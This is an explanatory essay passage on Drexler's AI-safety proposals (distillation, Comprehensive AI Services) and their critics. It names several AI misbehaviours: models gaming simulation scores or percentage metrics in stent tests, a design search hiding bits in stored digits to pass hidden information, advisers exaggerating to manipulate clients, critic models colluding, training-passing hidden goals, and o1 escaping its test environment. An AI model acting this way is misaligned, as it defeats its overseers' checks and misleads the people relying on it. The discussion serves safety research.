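Drexler's appendix describes an engineering design system that combines these measures. A user might ask it for a light aluminium bracket to hold 50 kg, 20 cm from a wall, without sagging noticeably.

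The request first goes to what Drexler calls a chat-and-sketch bot, which asks what "noticeably" means and produces a labelled drawing and a table of requirements. A specification generator turns these into a physical description that contains none of the conversation. The description gives a force F of 500 N at a distance L of 200 mm, a stress of at most 120 megapascals (MPa) and a sag of at most 4 mm. If a requirement is ambiguous or impossible, a specification explainer sends the problem back through the bot.

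A design searcher then has design generators propose candidates, and evaluators score them. For a rectangular bar of width b and height h, made of a material with stiffness E, the evaluators can use two textbook formulas:

stress = 6FL / (bh²)  and  sag = 4FL³ / (Ebh³).

| Candidate (width × height) | Stress | Sag | Mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat bar, 40 × 10 mm | 150 MPa | 5.7 mm | 216 g | Fails |
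| Flat bar, 40 × 12 mm | 104 MPa | 3.3 mm | 259 g | Passes |
| Upright bar, 10 × 25 mm | 96 MPa | 1.5 mm | 135 g | Passes |

The formulas don't cover the area around the screw holes, so the evaluators send the upright bar to a simulation server for a detailed check. If it passes, the explainer and the bot turn the result into a drawing and a few sentences for the user.

A curator decides whether the design is new and good enough to store in a catalogue. Instead of this particular bracket, the curator would store the general rule that the height must be at least √(6FL/(b × permitted stress)). When someone later asks for a 10 mm wide bar to carry 800 N at 250 mm, the generators can start from a height of 31.6 mm without a search. The specialists all restart between the two requests, and only the catalogue has changed. Drexler compares this to memoization, the programming technique of saving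 a calculation's result to avoid repeating it.

| Part | What it works with | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-and-sketch bot | The user's language, drawings and preferences | Skill at engineering design |
| Specification generator and explainer | Diagrams and physical quantities | The user's identity and reasons |
| Design searcher and generators | Shapes, materials and catalogue entries | Human language |
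| Evaluators and simulation server | Mechanics and the limits to check | The purpose of the bracket |
| Curator and catalogue | Designs, with tests of novelty and performance | Conversations and users |

The catalogue is the only place where the design system accumulates information, so it needs guarding. Ten unnecessary decimal digits in a stored height can hold 33 bits, which a search process could use to pass information to later runs. Drexler recommends storing designs in a standard, compact form, mainly to make them easier to find and reuse. Rounding every dimension to the precision a workshop can cut would also remove the spare digits.

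Systems with a similar layout already exist. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2026), AI models work from written briefs with numerical pass/fail requirements, such as a maximum stress of 246.7 MPa for the frame of an off-road vehicle. Separate software runs the simulations and reports the failures. In May 2026, none of 400 first attempts by agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 met every requirement. With repeated feedback, GPT-5.5 fully solved 9 of 50 briefs. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that also retrieves stored knowledge when it generates concepts, somewhat as Drexler's generators consult the catalogue. These systems show that the division of labour can work, but they use general-purpose models, so they don't show that it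 can work with components as limited in knowledge as Drexler wants.

A designer's ignorance of people would cause problems even with the bracket. If someone leans on it sideways with a force of 300 N, the stress reaches 144 MPa in the upright bar, which is over the limit, but only 19 MPa in the heavier flat bar. The designer can't anticipate that someone will lean on the bracket, so either the user has to mention it or the bot has to know enough about how people use shelves to ask. Most of the pressure to add general knowledge will therefore fall on the bot, because it talks to people. Drexler's architecture can tolerate a fairly knowledgeable bot as long as it passes on only physical requirements.

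The evaluators are another weak point, because a search finds whatever scores well. In one of Starostina and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra was given the numbers without the physics and proposed a change that exploited a quirk in how the simulation supported the stent but brought no real improvement. In other tests, where the model was told that the part was a stent, two of three answers lengthened it, which made its shortening look smaller as a percentage of its length. The researchers used an absolute limit to rule this out.

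### Safe parts and risky wholes

Drexler points out that combining narrow specialists can produce very broad abilities, as in engineering teams and market economies, and that safe components could therefore form a dangerous system. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If capability C requires both A and B, and one agent has only A while another has only B, neither can reach C alone, but together they can. This couldn't happen if every capability depended on just one other, because any chain leading to C would then start from something one of the agents already had, and that agent could reach C alone. The proof rules out certifying a system as safe by testing its parts separately.

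The arrangement of the specialists also matters. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which language models deliberate can dramatically change the outcome. Developers who rearrange approved specialists would therefore need to retest the system.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings for a financial report, another extracts the figures, another analyses the trends and a coordinator writes the summary. But every useful combination of specialists would meet that description, including the bracket system. Another part of their test is more informative: whether the group can do this across many unrelated fields.

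Drexler also lists monitoring at internal interfaces as a research topic. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that a monitor that could read every agent's context would reduce the multi-agent problem to a single-agent one, but that the agents may belong to different parties. A company could monitor its own bracket system, but perhaps not a simulation server it rents from someone else.

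The hardest problem is that circuit design and strategic planning lie on a continuum, as Drexler concedes. Both use means-ends analysis, which involves comparing the current situation with the goal, finding a step that reduces the difference and treating any obstacle as a new goal. In the bracket search, the stress is too high, so the searcher makes the bar taller. That adds weight, so it makes the bar narrower. A planner trying to win a contract could follow the same procedure with rivals and officials in place of height and width. The bracket searcher doesn't do this because its format cannot represent rivals or officials and it can only return a design.

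This protection weakens as the requests get larger. Designing a shelf mostly involves loads and materials. Designing a warehouse also involves workers and delivery schedules, and a plan for a logistics company has to consider competitors, regulators and prices. The search procedure can stay the same while the format expands to describe more of the world. Somebody would have to decide where to stop, and Drexler leaves open where the boundary lies between low-risk tools and high-risk agents.

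## From the 2015 report to Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler kept working on the relation between tools and agents. He circulated a series of documents among AI safety researchers between December 2016 and November 2018, and FHI published them in 2019 as *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report of about 200 pages. In it he describes Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model in which general AI capability comes from many services that each perform tasks for a client, so no single agent has to be able to do everything.

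The argument starts from research and development. If AI can gradually automate any human task, it can also automate the tasks that make up AI research. Designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for better network architectures are separate jobs, and none of them requires a system that can do all the others. As AI takes over more of these jobs, AI technology improves faster without any system having to rewrite itself. General intelligence then amounts to the service of developing new services. If a hospital wants a program to schedule its operating theatres, development services interpret the request, then build, test and deliver a scheduler that can't itself build other systems. The development services take no part in running the hospital.

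### What Drexler kept

In the 2019 report, Drexler lists ways to constrain AI systems from outside and labels the list as adapted from the 2015 report. The two versions compare as follows:

| 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|
| Intelligence distillation, to control what a system knows at the start | Model distillation, to limit how much information it holds |
| Knowledge metering, to control what it takes in | Knowledge metering, to limit the scope of its information |
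| Checkpoint/restart, to control what it retains | Checkpoint/restart, for the same purpose |
| Focused curricula, to train specialists | Focused curricula, for the same purpose |
| Modular architectures, to combine specialists | Specialist composition, for complex tasks |
| (no separate entry) | Optimization applied as a constraint |

The added entry generalises secondary distillation. Optimising a machine for one job removes what the job doesn't need, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Drexler expects the same of AI systems if developers penalise them for the computing they use, and he notes that developers can set the penalty to shape the system instead of matching the market price of computing. The comparison works best when abilities compete for space. If a network translates and plans with largely the same machinery, removing its ability to plan may save little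 computing.

In 2015, Drexler used the distinction between learning and competence to explain how a system could be superintelligent and know almost nothing. He also applies it more widely in 2019, to describe how a whole industry might work. Thousands of self-driving cars would send their experience to a central development process, which would train a new version for every car to download. Each car would drive without learning, so developers could test a version before release and know that it would stay the same afterwards.

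Drexler still relies on limiting information at the boundaries of a system, since a component can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. He also adds a way to monitor systems by the services they call on. A system that organises food production might reasonably use services for preparing and delivering food. If it calls on one for synthesising neurotoxins, its operators can notice this without understanding its internal workings, and they should investigate. But they can see the call only if the knowledge of neurotoxins is in a separate service.

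Comprehensive AI Services describes an engineering design system with much the same structure as the one in the 2015 report. The main addition is a model, trained on sources such as news, fiction and law, that predicts what people would approve or disapprove of. Such a model might account for the possibility that somebody could lean on the bracket, which the 2015 system had no way to anticipate. It could do so only because it contains a great deal of information about people.

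### Distillation as a fallback

Drexler's 2015 proposal depended on distillation because every specialist descended from a nearly empty learner. In the 2019 report, he gives distillation one of 40 sections and refers readers to the 2015 report for an earlier but deeper treatment. He reserves it for a near-worst case in which the ability to build AI has become entangled with opaque systems that nobody trusts, and development has reached "the edge of a cliff". Even then, he offers it as an example of what developers could do, without prescribing it.

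This is because he expects most developers never to get that close. Less capable systems come before highly capable ones, so a company with AI that can improve AI can use it for ordinary, inspectable development before anything dangerous exists. This relies on the 2015 assumption about the order of events. If that assumption holds, CAIS needs no rescue procedure. The drawback is that services on this main path come from ordinary training, so nobody can argue that they are safe on the grounds that they started with no knowledge.

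### Broad knowledge for a narrow task

Drexler acknowledges this drawback in a section on machine translation. Translating text is a well-defined task, but doing it well can require knowledge of history, sport, chemistry and human motives. Google's researchers had recently trained one network on 12 language pairs. It had 278 million parameters, no more than their network for a single pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. In Google's multilingual systems, sentences with the same meaning also produced similar internal patterns whatever language they were in. Drexler thinks a system's task can be bounded without limiting its knowledge, and he concludes that developers would do best to divide expertise loosely, for efficiency, without trying to restrict what any part knows.

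This gives up part of the 2015 safeguard. Even with a bad goal, the bracket searcher couldn't make plans about rivals or officials, because it lacked the concepts. A translator that has read millions of documents has all the concepts it would need, so its developers must trust that training has led it to use them only for translating, which is harder to establish in an opaque system. Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example shows how a system can pass every test in training while pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend.

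Drexler relies on other protections in place of ignorance. Training rewards only the task and penalises wasted resources. The translator can start afresh with each text, as in 2015, and return only a translation, although a page of prose gives it far more room to influence people than a list of bracket dimensions. Other AI systems check the work. Drexler argues that untrustworthy systems will find it hard to collude when there are many of them, with different histories and tasks, and when any one critic can expose a deception. Collusion is harder still among fixed copies that keep no memory, because they can't build up an understanding over repeated dealings.

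The value of those checks depends on how different the systems are. Critics copied from one base model may share a blind spot or, as Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest, a hidden trait. Dividing knowledge loosely makes a translator better, but it also makes the systems more likely to share a base model.

Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. He warns that similar knowledge could create enormous risks if it served autonomous, profit-maximising corporations.

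### Whether services can compete with agents

Even a safe system of services gives people little protection if customers prefer something else. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that they will. Gwern points out that people who ask for directions really want to be at their destination. A tool that only gives advice also leaves a person in the process, and that person limits its speed. By Amdahl's law, if human work takes up a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. If a design takes five hours of computing and five of human review, even an infinitely fast computer only halves the total time.

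The reviewer may also stop being useful. Gwern reports that in chess played by teams of people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can decide which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to compute should learn faster than one that learns from whatever it is given. It can also choose to do nothing, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool on any problem. But Gwern counts even a network focusing on one part of an image as an action. A service can make such choices within a fixed budget and stop when it delivers its answer. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect services to act, but a much weaker reason to expect them to have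 long-range goals.

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo adds that many tasks don't divide neatly, and gives writing his comments as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, drawn from conversations, reading and general knowledge, and revise it as he wrote. He doesn't see how separate services would share that work. Developers could let the parts learn their own ways of dividing it, which Ngo expects to work better than divisions designed by people, but then nobody could say what each part was for.

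He adds that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, which favours building those faculties once. Suppose 50 services each need 100 units of training, 80 of which go to skills they all share. Training them separately takes 5,000 units. Training the shared skills once, then each service for another 20 units, takes 1,080. Drexler's 2015 procedure would make the same saving without a single agent, because it teaches a learner generic lessons before copying it. But the saving does give developers a reason to put as much training as possible into the shared stage, and every specialist then starts with broad knowledge.

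A person or an AI must also decide which services to use. Ngo expects that combining them for new tasks will take a broad understanding of the world and long-running plans, so the coordinator could become the kind of agent that CAIS was meant to avoid. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep the executive and may give the AI a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed with Ngo that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

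### Drexler's reply and two assessments

Drexler replies that customers pay for results such as a translated page, a designed aircraft or a self-driving car, and that no such service needs every ability. Some services can be agents if they are stable products with limited tasks. He thinks a general agent that rewrites itself offers no compelling value, because development services could supply anything such an agent could do.

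Drexler distinguishes tactics from strategy when he discusses speed. Machines will take over missile defence and financial trading because people are too slow. A strategy takes longer to carry out, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can instead offer people excellent options. If a company spends a week choosing a plan that takes a year, removing the human choice saves about 2% of the time. This argument is weaker for frequent decisions of middling importance, where people are most likely to give up control. If an AI makes 100 changes to a program in a day and each needs ten minutes of review, the reviewer has nearly 17 hours of work.

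An adviser could also manipulate the person who chooses. Drexler proposes scoring advice by how well it would work if followed. Suppose a plan is worth 100 to a client who adopts it, and that clients adopt it 40% of the time after an honest description and 80% after an exaggerated one. An adviser scored on actual results can raise its expected score from 40 to 80 by exaggerating. If it is instead scored on the plan's results assuming the client adopts it, it gets 100 either way and gains nothing by exaggerating. Drexler concedes that companies competing for customers may still favour advice that is merely appealing.

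Drexler thinks somebody will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, and he hopes that superintelligent services for security and planning will be in place by then. Timing matters because anyone who wants power over others has a motive to build such an agent before the defences are ready.

Two reviewers found the model attractive but were unsure about that competition. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. He also wondered whether an AI could handle rare problems, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, without something like general common sense. He reasoned that if services are less effective than agents, people will eventually feel pressure to build agents. He could not see why Drexler disagreed, and he reached no firm conclusion.

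Peter McCluskey was about 50% confident that CAIS, together with normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), he says one of the weakest parts of the analysis is the assumption that relatively responsible organisations will be well ahead of others. He also notes that once a program has memory, it becomes hard to say whether its goal is narrow. McCluskey suggests that AI experts should treat it as a "fire alarm" if developers find they must give systems broad goals to compete.

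Ngo was more sceptical, although he agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman system appeared. He valued CAIS mainly as a research agenda and thought technical researchers should still concentrate on agents with unbounded goals. He reasoned that cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, which is more than the 4.5 points removed by cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths.

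### How the expectations compare with AI in late 2026

Drexler's account of AI research has held up well so far. Companies are automating the work task by task, with people directing it. He expected people to move from technical work to describing tasks and judging results, so further automation will still fit CAIS as long as people keep those two roles.

Developers also still release AI in numbered versions. A company trains a model, tests it and gives many customers the same fixed parameters, so development remains largely separate from use, as Drexler expected.

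Drexler's specialists have mostly not appeared. GPT-6 Astra, which redesigned the stent, can also write software and translate. Developers usually train a model on a very broad range of text and adapt it afterwards, which is closer to what Ngo predicted. Drexler proposed almost the reverse, teaching one subject to a system that starts with almost no knowledge. Even the data-filtering experiments train models on broad data with a subject removed.

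Customers have also wanted agents, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the advocacy site If Anyone Builds It, gives this demand as a reason AI companies build them. The evaluation organisation METR has found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people, doubles in a matter of months. Checkpoint/restart gives less protection as tasks get longer.

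Many agents also keep notes that they can read in later sessions. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the notes carry information from one task to the next, so the product as a whole accumulates knowledge. McCluskey had this complication in mind. Notes are at least easier to control than parameters, because people can usually read them and can always delete them.

The warning sign McCluskey described has not clearly appeared. Agents usually receive a goal from a user and stop when they finish, so broad knowledge has not so far required broad, lasting goals. But a system with a limited goal can still use means that go beyond its task. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The task was narrow, but the model knew enough to go outside it. A specialist that had never learned how computer networks work would have found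 that much harder.

### Drexler's recent writing and the reception of the 2015 report

Drexler, now at the research organisation RAND Europe, has continued the argument on his site AI Prospects. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of articles, he writes, "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." He argues that people can direct superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas.

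However, he has made more room for general models and agents. In his open agency model, some AI systems propose plans and others carry them out, with opportunities for people to intervene. For a trip, for example, AI can suggest itineraries and an agent can then make the reservations. The summary of a June 2025 article that Drexler lists in *AI Prospects* describes being a generalist as "a specialized role". That fits today's general models better than the specialists in the 2015 report do. Ngo's worry about the coordinator remains, because the generalist that assigns the work still has the widest view of it.

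These articles have found some influential readers. In *Import AI 441*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2026) presents Drexler as turning attention from single systems to an ecology of them. In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Owen, an admirer, calls a deep rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of Drexler's thinking and admits that the writing can be frustrating. One commenter on the essay complained of "vague big metaphors" that explain no mechanisms. That criticism applies less to the 2015 report, which at least sets out a procedure.

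Few people have discussed the 2015 report on its own. The reading list that Pablo (2022) edited for the Effective Altruism Forum includes responses by Alexander, McCluskey, Ngo and others to the 2019 report. Drexler's biography, *About the Author*, mentions "three books and a technical report", and the report it names is the 2019 one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, includes "Capability Distillation" in its survey of AI safety research. The heading alone doesn't show that the survey drew on Drexler's work, because "distillation" more often refers to the method of Hinton and colleagues. A Polish translation of the 2015 report, *MDL destylacja inteligencji*, appeared in April 2021.
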